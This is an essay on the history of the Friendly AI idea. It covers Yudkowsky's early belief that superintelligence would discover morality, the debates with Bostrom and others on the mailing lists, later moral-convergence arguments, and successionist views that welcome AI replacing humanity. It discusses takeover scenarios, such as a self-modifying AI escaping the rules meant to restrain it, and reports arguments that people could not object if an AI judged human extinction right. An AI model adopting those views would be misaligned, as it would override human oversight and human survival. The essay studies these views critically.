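# Friendly AI and the Greater Good: Should Making Superintelligence Benevolent Come First?

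## What Friendly AI meant, and why the greater good was set against it

Friendly AI is the name Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, gave to an AI whose own goals lead it to benefit people and not harm them. He developed the idea in 2000 and 2001, among a small group of people who expected technology to produce superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Many of them thought such a mind would determine the world's future, but they disagreed about how much effort to put into making it benevolent towards humans before it arrived. Some thought anyone who cared about the greater good, meaning whatever is best overall from an impartial standpoint, whether or not it favours humans, had reason to treat that benevolence as a side issue. Others, eventually including Yudkowsky, thought it came before everything else.

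### The Singularity and the people who expected it

Most of the argument took place on two email lists. The older one belonged to the Extropians, a branch of transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to extend human life and abilities. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) named Extropianism and transhumanism as the intellectual heritage of his circle and noted how individualist and anti-authoritarian both were. The later list, SL4, was Yudkowsky's own. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of his scale for how strange a future people can discuss calmly. In 2000 he and a few backers founded the non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By the middle of 2001 it had its own Friendly AI project and was urging other AI projects to take up the problem.

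The word "Singularity" came to the lists from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who used it for the point where his attempts to extrapolate technology broke down. Vinge thought the old models could no longer be used to predict events once there were intelligences greater than our own. Yudkowsky (2001) used the word for the event itself, the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the near-book-length paper that set out his proposal. People on the lists had very different ideas of what the Singularity would bring. Some expected little more than enormously faster economic growth and an end to hunger; others expected the mass of the planet to become computers, with every human being living on inside them as software. For the dispute over Friendly AI, the Singularity is the point at which technology creates minds smarter than human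 ones, and those minds then drive events.

Yudkowsky wanted no mysticism about the Singularity. He wrote, "The Singularity is something really cool that happens when we press a button," and asked people with religious reasons for welcoming it to keep quiet about them. He used "Singularitarian" to mean someone who thought the Singularity desirable and worked to bring it about.

People disagreed about how fast it would go. In a September 2000 Extropians thread, *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, one contributor contrasted a fast version with a slow one. In the fast version, the first AI or uploaded mind to exceed human intelligence pulls far ahead of everyone else within days, weeks or months. In the slow version, people add capabilities to their own minds over a long period, until the biological part is so small that its death might go unnoticed. The contributor thought the slow version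 was more likely.

Yudkowsky expected the fast one because of seed AI, an AI designed to understand and improve its own code. Each improvement makes such a system better at finding the next, and it can also add hardware and run on transistors that switch far faster than neurons fire. The result could be a hard takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence too fast for people to intervene. Yudkowsky spoke of days or hours. He thought this was the most likely outcome, and that a designer should assume it even if it wasn't, just as an engineer planning a toll bridge assumes ten times the expected traffic and most of it fifteen-ton trucks. An AI that stayed Friendly through a hard takeoff would presumably stay Friendly in charge of a city's traffic lights, but the reverse is much less certain.

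If this picture is right, the first AI to improve itself past the human level could have "nearly absolute physical power over our world", and whatever that system aims at will happen. On the slow version, there would be many minds, most of them descended from human ones, and time to correct mistakes. Those who argued about Friendly AI and the greater good mostly had the fast version in mind.

### What "Friendly" covered

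Friendly AI started as a digression in September 2000, when Yudkowsky broke off from a technical paper, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, to write what he meant to be a short companion piece. Eight months later, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) told the Extropians that the companion piece was more than twice as long as the rest of the paper. Version 1.0 followed in June 2001 as *Creating Friendly AI*.

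The proposal is about an AI's goal system, the part that determines which outcomes it acts to bring about. Yudkowsky began with a thermostat, which turns on the heat at 72 degrees and the air conditioning at 74, and so steers a room towards 73 without any representation of what it is doing. A mind with goals represents how the world is and how it should be, and predicts what each available action would lead to. It scores the actions by those predictions and takes the one with the highest score. The scores ultimately depend on a few "supergoals", which are desirable in themselves. Everything else is a "subgoal", desirable only so far as the system predicts that it will serve the supergoals. An AI that studies chemistry to cure a disease has no reason to continue once studying chemistry stops helping with the cure.

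Friendliness belongs at the top of this scheme. The formal definition covers "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by any AI that can make real-world plans, however advanced it becomes. The paper's list of questions and answers more plainly describes a Friendly AI as one that does what people ask so long as nobody else gets hurt, and that causes no involuntary pain, death or alteration. The same list defines an unfriendly AI as "An AI that starts killing people." Some readers objected that morality is relative and the word therefore empty. Yudkowsky replied that if 95 per cent of the Earth's population would personally regard the extermination of humanity as a bad thing, the programmers had at least one definite target.

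The definition specifies a kind of behaviour and leaves open what inside the machine produces it. The author said explicitly that he was not proposing to copy human instincts for friendship. But he thought only one sort of mechanism would work, and he ruled out obedience. A mature Friendly AI would refuse any request from its programmers that it would refuse from a stranger, and would give their moral opinions no more weight than anyone else's. His model was Martin Luther King, rather than "some lumbering robot".

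The case against relying on obedience comes from the seed AI, a system that can rewrite all of its own code. Such a system can also rewrite any rule added to restrain it, and has a reason to do so if the rule interferes with its goals. As Yudkowsky put it, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." His illustration was Gandhi, who was free to make himself cruel but never did, because by the values he already had, hurting people would have been terrible. A Friendly AI would keep its benevolence for the same reason. It would be able to change its goals, but corrupting them would be an unfriendly act by the goals it already has.

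Yudkowsky divided the work of building a Friendly AI into three parts. The AI has to make particular decisions correctly, be able to learn what counts as correct, and have goals that give it a reason to learn this. He thought only the last part was specific to Friendly AI, since any project advanced enough to need Friendliness would already have solved the general problem of learning. In his view, an AI with the right goals would look for errors in its original moral instruction and correct them. He went so far as to imagine a "truly perfect" Friendly AI that would do the right thing even if all its programmers had been wrong about what that was.

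### The objection

Against this, somebody whose concern is the greater good can argue as follows:

1. The thing to aim at is the best outcome overall, from an impartial standpoint.
2. Friendliness is regard for human beings.
3. What is best for human beings and what is best overall can differ.
4. So anyone who aims at the best outcome overall should give Friendliness low priority.

Nobody on the lists is known to have set out the argument in this form, and it is fairer to call it a family of views than a single position. The closest thing to a plain statement came from Sebastian Hagen, a member of the SL4 list, in the autumn of 2004. He gave his ultimate aim as "whatever has objective moral relevance". He admitted that he didn't know what that was, and concluded that for now more intelligence should be put to work on finding out. He reasoned that if nothing had objective moral relevance,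 then none of his choices mattered morally either, so he could leave that possibility out of the calculation. Michael Wilson (2004), in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, quoted these lines to attack them, answering that an agent who really had such a goal would look like a time bomb to other reasoners. In the same message, replying to someone else, Wilson dismissed the wider mood of "let's just create a Singularity and see what happens". Hagen's lines contain the first step of the argument and much of the third, but not the conclusion about priority.

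One can reject the opening step. In an Extropians post of December 1998, Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, granted for the sake of argument that it might be slightly immoral to put a premium on human survival. He said that people should do it anyway, "simply because we want to survive", and so was willing to put human survival ahead of impartiality.

The second step is less certain than it looks. The short definition of Friendliness mentions only humans, but the working model in *Creating Friendly AI* has the AI try to fulfil the requests of "sentient entities", which includes any mind that can have wishes. The perfect version is even supposed to cope with discovering that Friendliness was the wrong thing to ask for. So it was less clear than critics suggested how far a Friendly AI would favour humans over everything else.

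The conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are true. Even if we know that two things can diverge, we don't yet know whether they will, or what a person should work on first. The argument needs another premise, and any of four quite different beliefs could serve as one.

One candidate for the missing premise is that a superintelligence will find out what is right and act on it. The best outcome would then follow whatever goals the programmers start with, so careful work on those goals would be unnecessary. Yudkowsky (2000) wrote in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?* that if there is an objective morality, "the initial suggestions will get junked anyway".

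Another is that value does not depend on human beings. This makes the third step a serious possibility rather than a bare one, because a future without people might be no worse than one with them. Christian Weisgerber, in the same thread, thought it hypocritical to mourn the passing of *Homo sapiens* without also mourning *Homo erectus*. The movement's membership rules allowed for this view. According to Yudkowsky, a Singularitarian could expect the Singularity to exterminate humanity and go on to better things, as long as he or she expected to die with everyone else.

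A person may also favor speed over care because they think each day of delay does more harm than the extra safety would prevent. Yudkowsky put the number of human deaths at 150,000 a day and wanted the Singularity "as fast as possible". He was arguing against people who wished to hold technology back and did not use the figure against Friendly AI, though others could.

Finally, someone may hold that the same effort does more good elsewhere, without denying that Friendly AI is important in principle. In an October 2007 exchange on the blog Amor Mundi, *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy* (2007), one participant attributes roughly this view to an opponent, who is described as giving more weight to solving immediate problems and much less to the argument that reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's value) should override everything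 else.

These beliefs are in tension. The appeal to speed counts human deaths, so it has little force for someone who sees no loss in humanity's disappearance. Someone who cared only about human beings could accept both the appeal to speed and the appeal to other work, so neither depends on the contrast between human good and the greater good.

### Secondary in value, low in priority

The objection also confuses two ways in which a thing can be secondary. It can be secondary in value, meaning that it matters less for its own sake than something else does, or doesn't matter for its own sake at all. Or it can be low in priority, meaning that other work should come before it. If children cross a river to get to school, a town council that cares only about educating them may still have to mend the bridge first, even though it doesn't value the bridge for its own sake. Conversely, people value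 few things more than breathable air, but in most places nobody needs to work to secure it.

Weisgerber's remark about *Homo erectus* concerns value. Even if it is correct, and the survival of human beings has no special claim, it does not follow that Friendly AI can wait. Someone who wants the future to contain as much happiness as possible, in minds of any kind, needs the first superintelligence to have that goal and keep it while rewriting itself. Giving an AI a goal and making the goal last is most of what Yudkowsky meant by the problem of Friendly AI, and his later case for its priority relies on the fact that even an impartial goal like this one depends on solving that problem.

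Giving Friendly AI priority could mean doing it first or putting the most work into it. The Singularity Institute said it believed Friendly AI was "the best technological challenge to confront first", comparing it with other technologies, above all nanotechnology, the manufacture of objects atom by atom. The Institute feared weapons made that way, and thought a safe AI would do more to protect the world from them than safe nanotechnology would do to protect it from AI. Within an AI project, Yudkowsky expected Friendliness to take at most a tenth of the programmer-hours needed for the rest, so someone who agreed that it came first could still spend most of their time on other work.

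All of this assumes that somebody has to give a superintelligence a good aim. If a sufficiently intelligent mind would arrive at the right aim from any starting point, that work is unnecessary and the effort can go to other problems. Yudkowsky had himself assumed that it would. In a November 2000 post to the Extropians, he admitted to having been "somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI, mostly because he had taken objective morality as the default.

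## The view that a superintelligence would find out what is right

Yudkowsky had assumed this since at least November 1996. In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) told the Extropians about a new essay, "Staring into the Singularity", which offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", namely to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. It was interim because he did not know what life was ultimately for. He thought a superintelligence could find out, and that the sensible thing to do until then was to build one.

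Within days, a reader named Tim Freeman objected that speed was the wrong aim. He wanted to maximize the probability of reaching the Singularity, and thought that any suffering in the meantime was small by comparison. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Interim purpose*, answered that the quickest path was also the most likely to succeed, since he doubted that the world would last long without a Singularity. He expected the new minds, which he called "Powers", to be ethical, and was "more certain of that than I am of the sun rising tomorrow".

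In December Yudkowsky explained the reason for the certainty. A person might cross a room to get a tissue, and want the tissue to stop an itchy nose. He argued that most such chains of subgoals end in a goal that evolution or upbringing supplied without justification. A mind that questioned all its goals would notice this and look for a goal that justified itself. He thought that such a goal, if one existed, would hold for every mind, just as a correct explanation of consciousness would have to cover every mind.

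The post's claim that the Powers would be ethical depends on a large condition, that a goal of this kind could "override built-in goals". Yudkowsky took this as a reason not to build in any goals, and warned that anything like the Laws of Robotics could backfire badly.

The view had serious reasoning behind it. In the *Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky observed that almost everyone he could look back on, including his own past selves, would have got the deepest questions wrong. A Neanderthal could not even have followed the discussion. He believed that at least as many fundamental arguments remained undiscovered as he had found so far. If people have come to see moral questions better as they understood more, it is reasonable to hope that a mind that understands far more will see them better still.

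### If nothing matters, nothing is lost

Two years after the announcement Alejandro Dubrovsky, another member of the list, asked for the chain of logic that led to the Singularity. Yudkowsky (1998) posted it. Ten years later Yudkowsky, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructed the argument from memory in order to take it apart. The two versions agree closely:

1. Start with no goals at all.
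2. Either something has value or nothing does. If nothing does, every option scores zero, so this possibility makes no difference to any choice, and one can act as if something has value.
3. Nobody knows what has value, and after some 2,500 years of philosophy the question is probably too hard for human beings.
4. A superintelligence could work it out, and would act on the answer.
5. So the thing to do is to create a superintelligence.

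The second step is arithmetic. Let p be the chance that anything matters, and suppose someone is choosing between options A and B. If nothing matters, both options have zero value, so the expected value of each is p times its value if something matters. The difference between their expected values is therefore p × (value of A − value of B), and the same option is better for any p above zero, whether 0.5 or 0.01. Sebastian Hagen was still using this reasoning on the SL4 list in 2004.

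Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, gave a "moderate probability" to a future in which a superintelligence becomes certain that all goals have zero value and stops. He saw no point in worrying about this possibility, because it cancelled out when comparing choices.

He had an answer to anyone who predicted that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. As he reconstructed it in 2008, such a person must be claiming either that wiping out humanity is right or that nothing is right. If wiping out humanity is right, no one has grounds to complain, though he saw no reason to believe that it is. If nothing is right, building a superintelligence is no worse than anything else, and the objection is self-defeating.

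By the autumn of 1998 he was taking the first of these seriously. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that they would not take people apart for their atoms. He added that his dedication to the Singularity would hardly change if the probabilities moved anywhere between 0 and 90 per cent. That December he wrote that he would defer to a superintelligence's judgement even if he knew that it would mean human death. This position was consistent, because someone who cares only about what is right has no reason to fear a mind that does what is right, whatever that is.

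### The chance that it acts on what it finds

The problem is in the fourth step. Let q be the chance that the new mind acts on what matters. The future scores 1 if the mind does so, and 0 if it doesn't or if humanity destroys itself first. Suppose that p is 0.5 and that taking time to prepare carries a 10 per cent risk that humanity destroys itself before the work is done. Rushing is then worth 0.5 × q, and preparing is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × q, where q may differ between the two cases.

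| q if people rush | q if people prepare | Value of rushing | Value of preparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.135 |

The 0.5 appears in every figure and never affects the ranking, so Yudkowsky was right that p cancels. But the ranking does depend on q. When q is 1 either way, rushing is better because waiting only adds risk. When preparation doubles q from 0.3 to 0.6, preparing is worth almost twice as much as rushing. In the last row, preparation does no good and rushing is again better, although neither option is attractive.

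With these figures, preparing is better whenever 0.9 times the prepared q is more than the rushed q. If q is above 0.9 for people who rush, no amount of preparation can make up for the delay. So someone can defend rushing by arguing either that q is very high or that nothing people do will raise it, without claiming that it is exactly 1.

The 2008 reconstruction leaves out q. The 1998 post mentions it only to say that the fourth step depends on two claims that were "very probable" and too complex to justify there. Yudkowsky summed up the second claim by saying that he didn't see "anything else for a superintelligence to do" than what was right.

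Yudkowsky's reply to critics who predicted extinction fails at the same point. He offered them a choice between "extinction is right" and "nothing is right", but most of them feared a third possibility, that extinction is wrong and a superintelligence might cause it anyway.

Bostrom said much the same during the December 1998 exchange. He was willing to suppose that a sufficiently intelligent mind could recognise good and bad, but he said that whether it would be motivated to act accordingly was a different question. Some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and he didn't see why wickedness should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. This makes q the chance that the mind recognises what is right multiplied by the chance that it then acts on it. If the first is 0.95 and the second is 0.3, q is about 0.29, and making the mind more intelligent may raise only the first.

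Bostrom proposed choosing a moral system that put great value on human survival and giving the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. Yudkowsky (1998) called building in moral drives "exactly the wrong answer". He asked Bostrom to define "human", and imagined a machine with too rigid a definition keeping people alive for ever while forbidding them to upload themselves or even relieve their boredom. He argued that any mistakes in the original formulation would either cancel out or grow, and that if they grew, nobody could predict where the machine would end up. If the alternative was extermination, he put the chance that built-in constraints would lead to "paradise" at 1 per cent. Bostrom thought that the risk of such a hell was slim and that safeguards could reduce it further, such as a clause letting human beings or their descendants overrule the other laws by democratic vote.

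Yudkowsky was right that somebody who writes a moral code for a superintelligence will probably get part of it wrong, and that the results could be terrible. This shows that careless preparation can lower q, but it gives no reason to expect a high q from a machine to which nobody has given any values. Yudkowsky had little more than hope that such a machine would turn out well. He admitted that if the new minds were not bound by morality "we have a REAL problem", and that he saw no way to find out except by trying it.

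In the same message Yudkowsky accepted the form of the calculation in the table, though he and Bostrom disagreed about the numbers. Bostrom had suggested that people should wait if postponing the Singularity by a year would dramatically improve everyone's chance of surviving it. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't care when it happened so long as it was within a thousand years or so, and that he would always accept a delay that improved the odds. He was in a hurry because he thought delay made humanity more likely to wipe itself out.

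Bostrom objected to an earlier step, the third. He said that people may not know the whole of morality, but everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. If they knew even a few such things, it was no longer clear that they should bring about a Singularity whatever harm that involved. Yudkowsky would say only that such torture was "with at least 90% probability, not right", though he said he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. He also held that any being short of a superintelligence had to respect the ordinary rules of social cooperation, and said he would not grossly violate them to reach the Singularity.

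Dubrovsky pointed out that the second step left out a possibility. Yudkowsky had considered only a single morality that holds for everyone and no value at all, but there might be several moralities, each depending on whoever holds it. A person could still do wrong in that case, so it can't be dropped from the decision the way the case with no value can. If what is good for human beings depends on what they care about, their extinction could be a disaster by the only standard that applies to them, however little it mattered to the machine. Yudkowsky granted the point and changed his wording, but said he knew of no such scenario plausible enough to weigh heavily against the Singularity. Dubrovsky also asked why the unknown value should be positive. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could know whether life was good or bad, and that in either case it was good for a superintelligence to find out and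 act on the answer. He was again assuming that the superintelligence would act on what it found.

Hal Finney, another member of the list, couldn't see what "absolute morality" might mean, since a moral system could be any program that ranks actions, and there are infinitely many programs. Yudkowsky said he didn't know whether one of them was the right one. He compared this to the problem of saying which description of the world is true, and hoped that a superintelligence would find a sensible explanation for both. The next month he suggested defining objective morality as "the set of choices made by an SI", meaning a superintelligence. That definition automatically makes q equal to 1, but it also makes the guarantee worthless. A machine that filled the galaxy with paperclips would by definition be doing right, and this would give nobody a new reason to build it.

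### How Yudkowsky came to reject it

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky said he could not even count the flaws in the argument, but he named two mistakes. He had thought of utility as a substance that outcomes contain, so that a meaningless life was one with none of it. In decision theory, a utility function represents only which outcomes an agent prefers and how strongly, relative to one another. Adding 100 to every outcome's utility changes no decision, so zero has no special meaning. He pointed out that a world in which everything mattered equally would also drop out of the calculation, just as a world in which nothing mattered would.

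The cancellation still holds after this correction, because options that tie cancel at any level. But his use of it did harm, because once he had satisfied himself that the meaningless case could be ignored, he saw no need to define "meaning" or "intelligence" rigorously, and so never had to look closely at what was left.

His other mistake was about the word "should". He had thought of it as a force that compels any mind to do what it concludes it should do. He had also assumed that whatever could compel any mind in this way was what people mean by "right". But there might be no reasoning that moves every possible mind, and even if there were, it need not lead to anything humans would recognise as good.

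Yudkowsky recalled that his younger self had not thought to state this second assumption. That is a little harsh on his younger self, because Bostrom had raised the matter in 1998. Bostrom said that "moral" and "good" are words in a human language, so it would be no surprise if their meaning had something to do with human concerns. Yudkowsky replied that someone could have defended a flat Earth in the same way, since "real" and "true" are also words in a human language.

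He also remembered having an answer to the standard objection that no "ought" can follow from pure logic, because every "ought" has to come from another one. He had replied that, by similar reasoning, every cause needs an earlier cause, so one could prove that nothing exists. He had concluded that morality, existence and consciousness were three linked mysteries, all probably beyond human understanding. In 2008 he thought that this had only moved his confusion from one place to another.

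A later discussion brought out a weakness in the argument's starting point. *Real meaning of life has been found*, a post by a reader who still accepts the old argument, quotes an article in which Yudkowsky says that an AI with a blank slate for a goal system can reason its way to a goal. A commenter asked why a system with no goals would carry out the calculation at all. If it has a goal, even just finishing the calculation, it may well discover that another goal would score higher by some measure, but it has no reason to care about that measure.

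Yudkowsky changed his mind in two stages, the first out of caution. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalled that by 2001 he thought designers should build in Friendliness just to be sure. It made sense to choose a design that would certainly be Friendly over one that nobody could be sure about. But he didn't think he knew whether a superintelligence that turned everything into paperclips was really possible. The April 2001 revision of the *Singularitarian Principles* supports this account. There he called it "probably true" that superintelligent meant super-ethical, and marked as "unknown" whether this would take the form of kindness and love.

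The second stage came, by his account, late in 2002, while he was trying to write a science-fiction story. The plot involved a physical effect that had no mind and did not evolve, but forced a particular future outcome and therefore whatever earlier events led to it. He had usually contrasted human intelligence with natural selection. With this third example, he saw that each of them "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". He called anything that does this an optimization process.

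An AI that scores its options by their predicted outcomes is a process that narrows the range of possible futures. This description doesn't specify how the AI ranks outcomes, so a powerful machine with a suitable ranking would steer the future toward any outcome. Yudkowsky found it natural to ask whether an agent with goals might come to see that some goals were better than others, but the question no longer made sense to him when he thought of such a process instead.

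He then reconsidered the AI he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that, so far as the design was coherent at all, it would have wiped out humanity for nothing. It would have turned everything within reach into generic tools: "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". This is roughly what one would expect from a machine told to gather the means to an end it never identifies.

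A commenter named Roko objected that not every mind is an optimization process of this kind, and that he had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to become one. If some minds can revise their goals as their understanding of the world changes, the insight shows that an indifferent superintelligence is possible, but not how likely one is. That possibility was still enough to refute the 1997 argument, in which such a bad outcome was impossible.

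In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky writes that he had known nanotechnology could kill everyone, but had believed that if humanity survived until the Singularity, the Singularity would be too smart to go wrong. He had built careful arguments for going ahead at full speed without complete knowledge, but he came to see that a good argument for taking a risk does not protect the person who takes it. He decided to stop, and to say that he was not ready to write code because he did not yet know how to do it safely.

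This account is Yudkowsky's own, written some six years after the last of these events, and he warned readers not to rely on it too heavily. He said he couldn't stand to read his old writing, people who were there had already corrected him once, and he was not sure of the order of events or even the years. One commenter thought most of it had happened about a year earlier. The mailing-list posts from 1996 to 1999 support his account of what he used to believe, but the evidence for what changed his mind in 2002 is mostly his own word.

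### Later arguments for moral convergence

Moral convergence is the claim that sufficiently intelligent minds come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. Yudkowsky defended it in the 1990s, and others have since defended it more carefully. In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen argues that moral convergence is more likely than Bostrom allows, using mostly premises that Bostrom accepts.

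Petersen begins by noting that goals are hard to specify. If a company tells its AI to make as many paperclips as possible, the instruction leaves open whether staples count, whether paperclips 20 nanometres long count even though they could not hold any paper, and whether paperclips count if there will never again be any paper, or any people to clip it. Programmers cannot settle all such questions in advance, so an AI with a goal of any complexity will have to learn what its goal is.

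This leads to a puzzle that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. Learning requires a standard of correctness. If an AI corrects its final goal by some further standard, that standard was its real final goal, but if it has no further standard, it is changing its goal arbitrarily and learning nothing. Petersen answers that an AI can look for the version of its goal that coheres best with everything else it believes and wants, and that coherence is too formal a standard to count as a goal itself.

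Petersen doesn't think coherence is enough to make anyone good, since a perfectly coherent Caligula could want as much suffering as possible. But he argues that an agent with coherent plans has to treat its later selves as partners in them. He illustrates this with a borrowed character called Hortense, who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. Hortense books a painful operation for next Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital.

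For software, though, it is unclear who those later selves are, because a program can copy itself, split, or merge its memories with those of another program. Petersen argues that a superintelligence would find no sharp line between a future self that carries out its goal and a descendant that does so. They are connected by the goal they share, and the AI is connected in the same way to its human designers, who directed it towards their goals just as it directs its successors towards its own. To work out what its goal really is, it will therefore have to ask what its designers wanted, and it can easily guess that they wanted paperclips people could use.

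If the designer was a mad scientist who hoped to turn everyone into paperclips, the AI will see that she too had predecessors, and that no sharp line separates her goals from other people's. In the end it has to find the most coherent way to take account of everyone's goals. Petersen thinks that doing this "plausibly just is ethical reasoning".

He acknowledges that the argument does not cover a superintelligence whose goal is so simple that it has nothing to learn, such as making as many objects as possible of one exact alloy, shape and size. If an AI like that can exist, he says, "we would still be in serious trouble". He also notes that the argument depends on several plausible claims, which are less likely to be true together than separately, and gives about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical.

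If q is 0.3 for people who rush, and delay still carries a 10 per cent risk, preparation is worth it when it raises q above one in three. Petersen also wants people to proceed very carefully, even though he thinks his figure is high enough to affect how much money should go to AI safety rather than, say, to saving people from starvation.

In the 2020s, people on forums for effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, have made a more direct case. Its first premise is that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks. The second is that a mind clever enough to take over the world would have to reason well about everything, including subjects like mathematics where there is nothing to observe, and so would discover the moral truths too. The third is that a fully rational agent will stop wanting to do something once it sees that it is not worth doing.

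Defenders again support the last premise with the example of the person who doesn't care about future Tuesdays. He knows all the facts, including that pain on a Tuesday will hurt as much as pain on any other day and that the names of the days are a convention. Still, most people feel that something about his preference is irrational. If it is, the argument goes, a wish to turn the world into paperclips can be irrational too. Defenders add that evolution shaped human beings to reproduce, yet people have reasoned their way to aims that have nothing to do with reproduction. In reply to the example of the clever psychopath, they say that he is not fully rational.

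Another version of this view starts from self-improvement. An AI that rewrites itself has to tell good changes from bad ones, which takes judgement about what is worth having. On this view, a mind with that much judgement would eventually apply it to its own goals and see that an endless supply of paperclips serves no purpose.

Some defenders of this view have revived parts of Yudkowsky's old argument. They say that if there are no moral truths then nothing matters, including human extinction, so only the case in which moral truths exist deserves any weight. They also accept that if a superintelligence correctly concluded that people should die, people would have no moral grounds to object. But they aren't certain of the view, and may still want much more work on safety. Their critics mostly attack the third premise. They argue that a mind only needs to be superb at prediction and planning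 to be dangerous, and that such a mind might not be rational in the sense that would make it give up a pointless goal.

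## The view that the greater good may not need human beings

A person can reject moral convergence and still see little reason to work on Friendly AI. On the successor view, the world could be at least as good if other minds replaced humanity. Someone who holds this view may expect a superintelligence to push people aside and may doubt that it will ever discover a moral truth. In 1998 Yudkowsky was ready to accept human death if a superintelligence judged it right. Successor theorists don't rely on a superintelligence's judgement, because they think people can already see why a future without humans might be good.

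### Mind children, Cosmists and worthy successors

The best-known image of this view comes from *Mind Children* (1988), in which Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described intelligent machines as the children of our minds. Life first passed on information through genes, and human beings then added culture, which they hand down through speech, writing and machines. Culture has so far needed human bodies to carry it, but Moravec expected robots as intelligent as people within about fifty years. He thought they would then maintain and improve themselves, so that culture could go on without us. In *Robot* (1999) he wrote that people should give these machines every advantage and bow out once human beings had nothing more to contribute.

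In *Robot*, Moravec imagines taxes on fully automated companies keeping biological humans in comfortable retirement on Earth, while the more adventurous turn themselves into machines and leave. His future therefore includes former humans as well as AIs that people build. Émile Torres, a philosopher who opposes both kinds of successor, insists on distinguishing them. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) points out that many people in Silicon Valley object to separate AIs displacing humanity but hope to become posthumans themselves. The difference matters for Friendly AI because anyone who hopes to become a machine needs the first superintelligence to leave them alive long enough to do it.

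Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who tried to build artificial brains, was much gloomier about the transition. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he predicted that humanity would divide over whether to build "artilects", godlike artificial intellects. "Cosmists" would want to build them, because they would see human concerns as tiny on a cosmic scale and creating such minds as the greatest thing people could do. "Terrans" would want to stop them, because artilects might exterminate everyone. De Garis sided with the Cosmists, though he took the Terrans' fear seriously and expected the quarrel to end in a war that would kill billions.

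Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field, is far calmer. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable. He gave four reasons: no government or organisation speaks for humanity and can decide how the world should be run; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they won't stop at human-level intelligence; and over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

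These reasons support a prediction about who will hold power, but they don't show that the result will be good, and Sutton said that the possible outcomes range from good to bad. He welcomes succession on other grounds. He divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust, stars, planets with life on them, and now designed things that can themselves design. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can make more of their own kind without understanding how they work. Sutton thinks that people will understand the minds they design and so be able to change them at will. (Today's AI systems fit this poorly, because developers train them on data and understand rather little of what results.) In his view, people can choose whether to regard the new minds as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. In a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026)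 urged people to embrace AI as the universe's next big step, with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". NUS News, a publication of the National University of Singapore, quotes him as calling the likely outcome an "unalloyed good".

The phrase "worthy successor" comes from Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm and a podcast. In June 2025 he gathered researchers and philosophers in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge to discuss it. In a report on the event, republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, he says the moral aim of advanced AI should be a mind so powerful and wise that people would gladly have it, rather than humanity, "determine the future path of life itself". He held a second symposium in New York that September, which Sigal Samuel describes in the Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella told the audience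 that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, and asked why people should insist on the torch if something else could carry the flame much further.

Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI came to the New York meeting, and Samuel thinks the view is becoming highly influential. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, AI researcher Jan Kulveit suggests that people who build a technology they believe to be dangerous feel a conflict, and that believing humanity's replacement would be no tragedy relieves it. This might explain why the belief spreads in AI companies, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

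### Intelligence, welfare and prejudice

Successor theorists hold that intelligence or complexity is good in itself, that non-human minds could have far more welfare than human ones, and that preferring human beings is a prejudice. They tend to treat these claims as one, but a person could accept any of them without the others.

Sutton's stages of the universe appeal mainly to intelligence and complexity. So does effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022. Verdon has faith in a drive in the universe towards ever more intelligent systems and wants people to help it along by developing AI as fast as possible. He has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

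One problem with this view is that a tendency in nature can be bad. Another is the difficulty of saying what there should be more of. A standard measure of a thing's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that could print a full description of it, and by that measure nothing is more complex than random noise. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across many circumstances, a machine that fills the galaxy with paperclips is enormously intelligent. People who admire intelligence are usually thinking of what human beings have done with it, such as science, music and jokes. Greater intelligence makes more of these possible, but a mind that doesn't care about them won't produce them.

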